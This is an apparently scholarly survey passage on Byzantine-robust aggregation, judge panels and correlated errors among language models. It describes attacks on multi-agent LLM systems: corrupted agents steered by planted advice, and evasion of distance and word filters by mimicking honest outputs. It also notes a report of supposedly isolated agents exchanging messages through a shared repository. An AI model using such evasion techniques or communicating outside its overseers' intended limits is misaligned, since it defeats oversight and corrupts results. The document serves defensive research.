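Dong Yin and colleagues analyzed two other rules in 2018. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. The geometric median, a much older rule, is the point with the smallest total unsquared distance to all the vectors. Every vector pulls equally on the result, however far away it is, so replacing (50, 50) with (5,000, 5,000) would not change it.

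| Rule | Result in the example | Corrupted inputs tolerated among n |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (10, 10) | none |
| Smallest squared distance to all | (10, 10) | one |
| Krum | (2, 2) | fewer than (n − 2)/2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | fewer than n/2 |
| Trimmed mean | (2.33, 2.33) | as many as it trims from each end, always fewer than n/2 |
| Geometric median | (2.31, 2.31) | fewer than n/2 |

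Unlike the two medians, the trimmed mean and Krum require an estimate of f in advance. Krum always returns a vector that some worker sent, while the other rules can return one that no worker sent.

In practice, people often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the vectors with the lowest scores. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust. A slightly modified version already had a guarantee from *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), which covers any minority of Byzantine workers. If the modified rule selects one vector, its distance from the honest average is at most

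1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))

times the largest distance between two honest vectors. The factor is 2.3 for two Byzantine workers among seven, and 8.1 for 50 among 101.

These guarantees all bound error relative to the spread of the honest inputs, and the proof for Krum shows why. If Krum selects a corrupted vector, that vector's score is no higher than any honest vector's. An honest vector's neighborhood leaves out f + 1 other vectors, at least one of which is honest, so its neighbors, even corrupted ones, are no farther away than some honest vector. The selected vector must therefore be close to the honest vectors if they lie close together, but the proof guarantees little if they are far apart.

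The original theorem requires honest gradients to be independent draws from the same distribution, with a spread that is small compared with the length of the true gradient. For seven workers and f = 2, the spread must be less than about one seventh of that length. In the example it is about one third, so the theorem doesn't cover the case even though Krum chose well. Later attacks exploit this spread. As Xu and Ounis recount, a few colluding workers can shift their vectors by less than the honest ones already vary, which gives a rule based on distance no basis for excluding them.

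### Disagreement among honest workers

Honest workers often disagree because they hold different data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe this disagreement with two numbers, G and B. The squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average must be, on average over the honest workers, at most

G² + B² · (length of the honest average gradient)².

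G allows for disagreement that remains even at the best model, and B for disagreement that grows as the model moves away from it. They prove that the breakdown point of any learning algorithm is then at most

1/(2 + B²).

The limit on the fraction of Byzantine workers, 1/(2 + B²), is one half when B = 0, one third when B = 1 and one sixth when B = 2. Disagreement among honest workers therefore lowers the limit, much as honest mistakes do in a vote. Below the limit, the unavoidable error is still proportional to G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With two Byzantine workers among ten, the fraction f/(n − (2 + B²)f) is 1/3 when B² = 0 and 1 when B² = 2, and it grows without bound as B² approaches 3.

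The proof constructs two situations that the server can't tell apart. Of ten workers, two have losses that rise steeply away from a distant value z, two have losses that rise steeply away from 0, and six have losses that rise gently away from 0. If the two workers with steep losses around 0 are Byzantine, the honest workers' average loss is lowest near z, because the six gentle losses have little effect on it. If the two workers with losses around z are Byzantine, the average is lowest at 0. Any output is therefore bad in at least one of the situations. A larger B allows the six losses to be flatter and z to be farther from 0.

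A robust rule can work even when honest workers' data differ widely. Allouah and colleagues ran a regression task with seven honest workers that each held a single data point and three Byzantine workers. A method based on the trimmed mean still learned the task under standard attacks.

### From gradients to answers

As with gradients, the average of several honest scores is usually a better estimate than any one of them. This is not true of final answers. If five candidates for the baker's problem give 54, 54, 14, 20 and 34, the vote returns 54, but the median is 34, which is wrong even though it lies in the middle.

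A pipeline can turn explanations into vectors and apply a robust rule to them, but this assumes that correct explanations lie close together. Suppose seven agents answer a question, and five give correct explanations that are worded differently and lie a distance of 1 from one another. The other two make the same mistake in nearly identical words, 1.2 away from the two nearest correct explanations. Krum with f = 2 gives each correct explanation a score of 3 and each wrong one 0 + 1.44 + 1.44 = 2.88, so it selects a wrong one. A vote on the final answers would have been 5–2 for the correct answer. This result is consistent with Krum's guarantee, since the selected vector is barely farther from the correct ones than they are from one another.

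Xu and Ounis tested corrupted agents that gave the same verdict as the honest plurality and cited real evidence, but distorted the reasoning. In a pilot with ten claims, they measured how far each explanation lay from the center of the honest ones, as an angle between vectors. One in ten honest explanations lay more than 57 degrees away, while the typical corrupted explanation lay between 33 and 49 degrees away, depending on the attack. A cutoff at 57 degrees would therefore keep nine in ten honest explanations but also let most of the corrupted ones through.

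In a larger test with 200 corrupted and 400 honest explanations, a filter based on these angles caught at most 8% of the corrupted ones when set to discard 5% of the honest ones. Comparing each explanation's words with those that most of the other agents used caught between 38% and 80%, so Xu and Ounis's claim that no filter can work on free-text explanations is too strong. An attacker can still evade the word comparison by copying the honest agents' vocabulary, and the comparison will miss mistakes that most agents share. A stricter output format reduced the spread of honest explanations about twentyfold and left the corrupted ones as far away as before, so distance could again help separate the two.

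### Scores from a panel of judges

Acharya and colleagues apply robust aggregation to scores, where it fits better. Each language-model judge rates an answer on several attributes, so its report is a vector. In their version of Huber's model, judge i fails with probability αᵢ, and the errors of a working judge average out to zero. The average of N reports then has an expected error of

(1/N) · Σ αᵢ(mᵢ − y),

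where y is the vector of true scores and mᵢ is what judge i reports on average when it fails. To show that this error has no limit, the proof moves one mᵢ away from y by a distance proportional to N, which cancels the benefit of a larger panel. A fixed scale rules out such an mᵢ, but the released data do contain a few numbers outside the scale.

Their alternative, RoPoLL, replaces the average with the geometric median. If a share 1 − α of the reports lie within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median lies within

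r · (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of it, wherever the other reports are. The factor is 1.03 at α = 20%, 1.34 at 40% and 3.6 at 49%. If two of three judges are within r, the result is within 1.15r.

The main theorem also guarantees a minimum probability that enough judges land near the truth, but this minimum is low for small panels. It is 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where β is a safety margin and α + β must stay below one half. With three judges, it is at most 31%, even if α = 0. With α = 30% and β = 15%, it takes about 270 judges to reach 95%. Acharya and colleagues say that their bound depends on N in the same way as a lower limit they prove for every method. However, that limit has a term that shrinks as N grows, while the distance in their own bound does not depend on N.

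The experiments used scores from 13 open-weight judges with 4 to 675 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Human raters supplied the reference scores for HelpSteer 2 and the preferences behind HelpSteer 3, while GPT-4 supplied the scores for UltraFeedback. Most tests used panels of three judges. Each judge's report had a fixed chance, from 0% to 50%, of being replaced with a false one. The table gives root-mean-square errors, and the two numerical comparisons are from HelpSteer 2, which uses a scale from 0 to 4.

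| False report | Geometric median compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Numbers far outside the scale | 9.2 against 4,951 at 40% corruption |
| Each attribute at its minimum or maximum, at random | 1.18 against 1.45 at 30% corruption |
| All zeros | within 0.3 of each other |
| Scores mirrored across the scale | within 0.3 of each other |
| True score plus unbiased noise | average slightly better |

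The gap is largest when reports fall outside the scale, but an estimate with an error of 9.2 on a four-point scale is also useless. Clipping the reports to the scale would have removed most of the average's error. A panel of three judges can tolerate only one false report, and at 40% corruption at least two of the three reports are false 35% of the time.

With random extremes, the geometric median reduced the error by 19% on the same three judges and did better than the coordinate-wise median. If the true scores are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5, a report of (0, 5) is within the permitted range on each attribute but far from the truth overall, and only a rule that combines both attributes takes that distance into account. The three judges, with 38 billion parameters in total, also beat a single judge with 675 billion, whose error was 1.55. That comparison favors the panel, since 30% of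 the single judge's reports were replaced and there were no other judges' reports to offset them.

The panel's small size explains the small gap for zeros and mirrored scores better than Acharya and colleagues' claim that such reports leave the average roughly unchanged. That claim would be true of false reports near the middle of the scale, but zeros are at one end. Suppose working judges are always exactly right. One zero among three reports lowers the average by a third and leaves the geometric median unchanged. Two zeros lower the average by two thirds and the geometric median to zero. By mean squared error, the geometric median is better when fewer than one report in six is false, and the average is better above that rate.

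Averaging was also the most accurate method when the injected reports were the true scores plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. It is the best possible method for errors of this kind. All the methods became more accurate as more of the real reports were replaced, so the real judges must have been less accurate than the noisy substitutes. With no injected corruption, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% higher than the average's, though the typical difference was under 1%.

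The injected failures affected each judge independently, whereas real judges' errors are correlated. The geometric median can't correct a bias that most of the panel shares. On UltraFeedback, three Claude models used as reference judges all scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points too low. A panel of those three would have scored it too low under either rule.

### Selecting an answer from robust scores

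Score errors affect selection only if they change which answer ranks first. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, which uses the geometric median to choose among answers. Worker agents each answer the question, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The evaluators exchange signed scores, and each one computes the geometric median of each answer's scores and selects the answer with the highest total. Because messages are signed and arrive within a known time, the system needs only a majority of evaluators to be honest, not two thirds.

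In earlier systems of this kind, one agent, the leader, proposes an answer for the others to accept or reject, so the group can accept a mediocre proposal when a better answer exists. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly. Jo reports 64 for a system that requires two thirds of the votes and 50 for one that requires a majority. These two figures assume that the leader proposes the worst answer that could still collect enough votes, which with nine workers is the fourth-best or fifth-best. The comparison does not include an ordinary majority vote over the workers' final answers.

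Jo tested resilience on one question with eight honest evaluators, adding Byzantine evaluators one at a time. Each Byzantine evaluator gave full marks to a corrupted worker's answer and zero to all the others. A correct answer stayed in first place with up to six Byzantine evaluators. With seven, the corrupted answer won, even though seven is a minority of 15 and the geometric median had therefore not broken down in the classical sense.

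The choice of rule mattered because the ordinary median of total scores would still have picked a correct answer with the seven false reports included. The honest evaluators gave two of the correct answers between 66 and 100 points and the corrupted answer between 0 and 39. With the false reports added, the medians would have been 66 for those correct answers and 39 for the corrupted one. The geometric median works on all five criteria at once, and the seven identical false reports all pull it in the same direction, while the scattered honest reports partly cancel one another's pull. Jo warns that high variance among honest scores makes the method vulnerable, and suggests that evaluators could debate to reduce it.

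Robust aggregation of this kind protects against corrupted evaluators but not against corrupted answers. DecentLLMs returns the answer with the highest score, so, like best-of-N, it fails whenever honest evaluators score one bad answer above the rest. The planted answers in these tests contained advertisements and altered numbers, which the evaluators easily marked down. But an ordinary wrong answer to the same question came fourth out of ten, ahead of two correct ones.

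## Measurements of shared errors among candidates and models

How well a panel protects against errors depends on how often its members err together. Several groups have measured this for language models since 2025.

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters err independently and each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, the majority's chance of error falls towards zero as the panel grows. With p = 0.8, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time with five voters, 2% with nine and 0.1% with 21. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) bounds the error of n voters by exp(−2n(p − ½)²), so the error shrinks exponentially as n grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and a large panel is almost always wrong.

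All of this depends on the voters making errors independently. If 20 of the 21 voters copied the other one, the majority would be wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single voter.

### What correlated votes are worth

Record each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The vote correlation ρ between two voters is then 0 if one voter's errors are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if both always err on the same questions. When all pairs have the same correlation, the share of wrong votes among n voters has a variance of

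p(1 − p)/n · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

A panel of m independent voters has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes,

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With n = 40 votes and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between them, the effective number of independent votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 40/20.5, or about two. A thousand votes would also be equivalent to about two, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

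The formula describes how much the vote share fluctuates, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. Suppose three voters are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, so the effective number of votes is 1.5. If errors tend to affect either one voter or all three, the majority can be wrong as little as 12% of the time. If they tend to affect exactly two voters, it can be wrong as much as 28% of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

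### A limit for any number of votes

Predicting the accuracy of a majority takes a fuller model of how errors coincide. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, borrow one from credit risk, where analysts use it for loans that default together. For each question, voter i has a hidden score

Zᵢ = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ,

and votes correctly if the score is below Φ⁻¹(p), the level that a standard normal variable stays under with probability p. All voters share W, which is high on questions that mislead everybody, while εᵢ belongs to one voter. Both are independent standard normal variables. Here ρ is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between hidden scores instead of votes.

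With unlimited voters, the individual parts cancel out. The majority is wrong when √ρ · W is above Φ⁻¹(p), and the probability of this is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.58, an infinite panel reduces the error only from 20% to Φ(−0.84/0.76), or about 13%. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated, no other way of combining their votes on yes-or-no questions can beat this limit.

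The latent correlation is higher than the vote correlation that it produces. For voters who are right 80% of the time, the model gives these figures:

| Latent correlation | Vote correlation | Error of an unlimited majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.24 | 0.13 | 4% |
| 0.58 | 0.35 | 13% |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

The effective number of votes depends on the vote correlation, while the limit depends on the latent correlation. Using the vote correlation of 0.35 in the limit would give an error of 8%, which is far too low.

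### Repeated samples from one model

A model that answers the same question 40 times produces 40 independent draws, since it generates each answer without seeing the others. The errors are still correlated when measured across questions, because the model finds some questions harder than others. If the model is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, the vote correlation is 1 and voting does not improve accuracy. The correlation is 0 if the model has an 80% chance of being right on every question, and a large vote is then almost always right.

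Most models fall in between. Suppose a model is always right on 60% of questions, right 60% of the time on another 30%, and right 20% of the time on the last 10%, where its wrong samples all give the same answer. Its accuracy is 80% and its vote correlation is 0.45. A vote over many samples gets the first two groups right and the last one wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 10% and goes no lower.

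Li and Hai measured shared errors among 28 models on four screening tasks. The models had to approve or reject 400 factual claims, 400 solutions to grade-school math problems, 357 short programs and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. About half the items were bad. In the math task, each bad solution contained one planted arithmetic error. Every model judged every item four times, which gave 174,384 votes.

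Repeated votes by the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A majority of three such votes was hardly better than a single vote.

The models had to cast these votes as one-word verdicts on finished work, which leaves little room for variation. Generated solutions probably vary more. PaLM-540B could not have gained so much from voting over 40 chains if all 40 always made the same errors. Wrong solutions can also reach many different answers, which splits the incorrect votes, whereas a verdict can be wrong in only one way.

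A small follow-up by Li and Hai found a similar pattern. When five models reasoned before voting on 200 of the factual claims, the latent correlation between repeated votes on false claims fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.98). Under the same instructions, the correlation between different open-weight models was 0.38.

### Panels of different models

In the main experiment, pairs of open-weight models from different families (groups of related models, usually from one developer) had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Mixed panels therefore gained only a little from adding models. Going from three models to 25 reduced the combined rate of wrong approvals and rejections by 21% for factual claims, 13% for programs and 11% for misconceptions. In mathematics, where many of the smaller models judged close to chance, the rate rose by 3%.

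*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. Each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The mean vote correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a majority vote of simulated judges with the same individual error rates but no correlation.

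Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because a third of the items came from those that human annotators disagreed on most. But the same measure gives 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on this task, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain all of them.

Kohli's correlation of 0.39 is more consistent with Li and Hai's of about 0.6 than it appears, because Kohli measured correlation between votes and Li and Hai's figure is a latent correlation. Kohli's judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average. At that error rate, a vote correlation of 0.39 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.59, which limits even an infinite panel to 72% accuracy, a level the nine judges had already reached. The close match may be partly luck, since there were three possible labels instead of two.

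Other panels were also worth only a few independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured ten open-weight judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 judge configurations that check product labels for online shops. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about images. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) followed daily calls on US stocks by models from three companies.

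| Study | Votes cast | Independent votes they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 |
| Bugaud | 17 | 2.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 |
| Zhang | 3 | 1.03 |

Bugaud's figure comes from a related formula. Zhang's is an extreme case because, when all three models gave a verdict, they all recommended buying at least 95% of the time. When one of those stocks fell, all three were wrong together. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same accuracy.

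Acharya and colleagues, who proposed the geometric median for panels of judges, found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between the yes-or-no error indicators in their theory. At that level of correlation, three judges are equivalent to about one and a half independent judges. Their main theorem, which assumes independence, can require about 270 judges, but at this correlation they would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

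### Agreement on the same wrong answer

When two models both answer a question incorrectly, they do the most damage to a vote if they choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

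Combined with the earlier figures, this gives a rough estimate of how often one model repeats another's mistake. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, with a vote correlation of 0.35. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 48% of the time. If they give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the second model repeats 29% of the first one's mistakes. If the models were independent and picked at random among three wrong options when they erred, the figure would be 7%.

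More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be because the questions that good models still get wrong have one very plausible wrong option. Shared errors harm a vote in the same way whatever their cause.

Shared mistakes also affect selection by a judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A reward model built from the same base model as the generator could plausibly have this problem in best-of-N selection.

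In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a court ruling issued after the models were trained. Others had "both" or "none of the above" as the correct answer, and the models tended to choose a concrete option instead.

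A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was well above their average accuracy of 75%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. But a vote of 15 independent models, each with 75% accuracy, would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors eliminated most of the potential gain from voting.

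They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. Fifteen random guesses among four options would include a correct one 98.7% of the time, so the figure is not evidence of knowledge.

### Unanimity and the choice of threshold

Shared errors make a large vote margin less informative. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the 319 items where they were unanimous, while independent judges of the same accuracy would be right on more than 99.9% of such items. Statistical tests also overstate the evidence if they treat every vote as a separate observation. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses seemed to show a significant difference (z = 2.03). Counting each pair once reduced this to z = 1.52, below the usual cutoff of 1.96.

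Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an item is good than approval by all but one judge. Li and Hai show this for nine judges who each approve 75% of good items and 25% of bad ones, with errors that are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. One dissent is normal on a good item because the judges err separately, but when they wrongly approve a bad item, they tend to do so together because they share a blind spot.

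The number of approvals to require therefore depends on the correlations and on how serious each kind of mistake is. Li and Hai estimated the error rates and correlations on half of the items, used them to choose a threshold for each panel, and tested it on the other half. They varied the weight of wrong approvals relative to wrong rejections from one quarter to four.

| Way of choosing the threshold | Average loss (scaled) |
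|---|---|
| Always a simple majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| By cost, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

The total reduction was about 16%, and more than four fifths of it came from considering costs at all. In a separate breakdown, choosing the threshold this way reduced the loss by about 20% for panels of different models, but by only 2% for repeated votes from one model. If all the votes are nearly identical, every threshold gives nearly the same decision. Measured correlations would be just as useful for setting an abstention threshold.

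### Diversity as a remedy

It is hard to tell in advance which models fail on different questions and so should be combined to reduce shared errors. Changing the prompt does little; in *SynthAVE*, a new prompt added less to the panel of judges than a new model family. The vote correlation there was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors remained after changes of family, prompt style and training seed.

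Studies disagree on how strongly shared errors depend on model family. Turkmen and colleagues estimated latent correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within families and 0.4 to 0.5 across them on medical questions. Li and Hai found no clear difference after controlling for capability, and the models in the Colombian test also clustered by capability rather than by company. Kim and colleagues found that both family and capability had effects. On the leaderboard with 71 models, shared errors were more closely associated with accuracy than with having the same developer. On the larger leaderboard, they were more closely associated with developer and architecture than with accuracy.

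A designer with labeled questions can select models by their measured errors. Turkmen and colleagues added models one at a time, each time choosing the one whose answer gave the most information about the correct label beyond the answers they already had. A panel of five models chosen this way had an error of 16.3% on the medical questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model in a representative run was wrong 16.9% of the time, so even the better panel gained little. A rule that penalized overlap between models more heavily did worse, with an error of about 17.3%, because it selected weak models.

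Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a way to predict shared errors when labeled questions aren't available. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, they compared the responses of 38 models to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two responses compress together than apart, after removing what length and character frequencies alone would explain. Models whose responses shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. In majority votes, panels of five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than random panels of similar ability. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning didn't reduce shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed.

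Bugaud tested a different remedy, which gives each family of models one vote. His 17 models belonged to eight families, one of which had five members. Each family first votes internally, and the eight results then go to a second vote that gives more weight to more accurate families. On 2.5% of the questions in one large test, the best model was right but an ordinary weighted vote was wrong. Family voting answered 26% of those correctly. But it lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on the 48% of questions that the best model and the majority both got right, and overall accuracy fell by about 0.1 points.

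Giving accurate families even more weight turned this into a gain of 0.5 points, but the same change caused a loss of 0.6 points on questions about text in images, where the largest family was particularly good. According to Bugaud's analysis, family voting helps when families are unequal in size, errors are more correlated within families than across them, and every family is better than chance. Two families were no better than chance on the text questions, which explains the loss.

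Kohli tested two established methods that weight judges by estimated reliability. They closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers.

### Counting common causes

The effective number of votes is not a breakdown point. If 40 highly correlated candidates all give the right answer, an attacker who edits individual candidates still has to replace 21 of them for a wrong answer to win. Correlation matters when the fault is in something that many candidates share. The useful count is then the smallest number of shared causes whose failure would give a wrong answer the most votes.

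Suppose a pipeline collects 40 candidates, and a fault in a model or prompt makes all the candidates that depend on it give the same wrong answer while the others stay correct. The number of faults needed to make the selected answer wrong depends on how the pipeline produced the candidates.

| Source of the 40 candidates | Faulty models needed | Faulty prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 1 |
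| One model, five prompts with 8 candidates each | 1 | 3 |
| Five models with 8 candidates each, one prompt | 3 | 1 |
| Five models with 8 candidates each, a separate prompt for each model | 3 | 3 |
| Five models with separate prompts, one of which supplies 24 candidates | 1 | 1 |

A single cause can therefore corrupt the result of forty samples from one model and one prompt, even though the breakdown point over candidates is 21/40. The larger numbers in the table are also too high if the causes themselves share a cause, such as a misprint repeated in all five prompts.

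Family voting looks better when judged by how many families must be faulty to control the vote than by average accuracy. If Bugaud's 17 models each had an equal vote, faults in three families would be enough to control a nine-vote majority. With one equal vote per family, five of the eight families would have to be faulty. But an attacker who corrupts models one by one needs nine models to control a flat vote and can need as few as eight under family voting, by choosing the smallest families.

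A cause of failure shared by all the models also limits how much adding models can reduce error. Suppose five models each fail independently on 10% of questions, and a separate shared cause makes all of them fail on 2%. If failed models always give the same answer, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Adding 20 more models of the same kind reduces this to 2.0%, while halving the shared cause and keeping the original five reduces it to 1.8%. Aksu proves that a shared cause sets a floor on the error rate only if it can push the voters' chance of being right below one half, so a cause that misleads a third of an otherwise reliable panel does not set one.

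Designers need to check that components they believe are independent actually are. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software repository.

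## Experiments that plant corrupted agents or answers

Researchers test how a selection rule behaves when several agents are deliberately corrupted, which measurements of natural errors don't show. They give some agents a misleading instruction, a false message or a weaker model, then check how often the group still answers correctly.

### Steering some of five agents

*The Consensus Trap* pairs its proof about corrupt majorities with an experiment in which five copies of a model answer the same question. One to four of the copies also receive a private line of text that confidently recommends the same wrong answer. The experiment covers five models and six benchmarks of math problems, logic puzzles and object tracking.

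Accuracy fell most sharply for Llama-3.3-70B on a task of tracking seven objects as they change places. A majority vote was right 98.4% of the time with one corrupted agent, 93.0% with two, 0.8% with three and 0% with four. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the six benchmarks when fewer than half of the agents are corrupted and when more than half are. It also includes a method in which the agents take turns writing a shared solution.

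| Model | Vote, 2 of 5 corrupted | Turn-taking, 2 of 5 | Vote, 3 of 5 corrupted | Turn-taking, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.0% | 88.5% | 15.4% | 78.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 69.7% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 83.3% | 79.6% | 24.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 88.7% | 94.7% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 79.3% | 77.8% | 41.4% | 58.1% |

With three of the five agents corrupted, Qwen3-30B's vote was still right 80% of the time, even though three matching wrong votes would always win. This experiment counts an agent as corrupted if it received the bad advice, whether or not it followed it, and Qwen3-30B often ignored the advice. Its accuracy on grade-school math was 75% even when all five agents had received the advice. The number of corrupted agents is therefore an upper limit on the number of votes the attacker gained.

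### Taking turns on one solution

In the turn-taking method, agents write a solution in a fixed order, each adding up to 100 tokens (word fragments) from where the previous agent stopped. The method doesn't require knowing which agents are corrupted. The system produces five solutions this way and takes a majority vote over their final answers.

Suppose the corrupted agents favor 34 as the answer to the baker's problem. One of them writes that 84 − 50 = 34 rolls are left. A clean agent can add that the baker then bakes 20 more, which makes 54. The next corrupted agent has to continue from a text that already contains this correction. In an ordinary vote, the clean agent's reasoning would have counted only as one vote for 54.

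Over all models and benchmarks, turn-taking beat the vote by 28 percentage points with three corrupted agents and by 22 with four. A theorem gives a condition for such progress. Suppose an honest turn improves the shared text by at least R on average, a corrupted turn worsens it by at most D on average, and a share ρ of the turns are corrupted. A full round of turns then improves the text on average if

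(1 − ρ)R > ρD.

When three of five agents are corrupted, this condition becomes 2R > 3D, so an honest turn must help more than 1.5 times as much as a corrupted turn hurts.

The researchers checked this on 32 algebra questions with Llama-3.3-70B. After each turn, they used a prompt without the bad advice to measure how strongly the text so far favored the correct answer over the attacker's target. In complete rounds, an honest turn raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.35 on average, and a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.05. A round with two honest and three corrupted turns therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.8 on average. However, only 57% of rounds raised the odds, and the theorem requires bounds that hold from any starting point, not just on average.

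Corrupted turns probably did so little damage because the corrupted agents had received only one line of advice and mostly continued the existing reasoning. Agents that argued for the wrong answer at every turn would each have a larger D, and two honest agents might not offset three of them.

With one or two corrupted agents, turn-taking was on average only 0.1 points more accurate than voting, but the difference varied widely between models. Turn-taking raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by several points and lowered that of the other four models by about one point on average. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-Coder on algebra questions with two corrupted agents, from 81.2% under voting to 64.1% under turn-taking.

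One reason for such losses may be that turn-taking does not isolate the candidates from one another. In a vote, a corrupted agent writes only one of the five candidates, but with turn-taking it writes part of each, so a sufficiently persuasive agent could spoil all five.

The final vote over shared solutions also has the usual one-half limit. In a test with more forceful advice, raising the number of shared solutions from 1 to 40 improved accuracy with three corrupted agents but reduced it with four.

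Debate, in which agents read one another's finished answers and then revise their own, helped much less. Compared with a plain vote, it gained 4.0 points when a majority of agents were corrupt and lost 5.2 when a minority were. Before the agents in a debate communicate, the corrupt majority has already written three or four complete arguments for the wrong answer.

### The claim of 85.7% fault tolerance

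Another approach gives more confident agents more influence. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer. An agent switches to a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident. The system then returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

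They report that this works with six Byzantine agents out of seven, or 85.7%, although the classical limit for agents without signatures is below one third. But the "Byzantine" agents in their tests were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. These agents tried to answer correctly and did not falsify their confidence. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers picked because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones tend to get them wrong.

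Many of the supposedly faulty agents were right. In one math test with self-reported confidence, the seven agents averaged 70% accuracy before they exchanged anything. Even if the one honest agent was always right, the other six must have averaged 65%.

A second version measures confidence with a small classifier, trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right, instead of asking the agents. This version chose correctly on all ten math and all ten safety questions when only one agent in seven started out right. Self-reported confidence chose correctly on 90% to 100% of the math questions but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions, which tested whether agents respond properly to requests that may only look dangerous.

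Both versions work only if agents report their confidence truthfully and are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose six agents answer 54 with a confidence of 0.95 and one liar answers 34 with a confidence of 1. In a fully connected network, all six switch to 34. Even if they didn't switch, 34 would win because its average confidence is higher. The breakdown point is therefore one agent in seven, as in best-of-N. A vote that sums the weights has a higher breakdown point, and the six honest agents would have won it easily.

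### Filtering by the receiver's own scores

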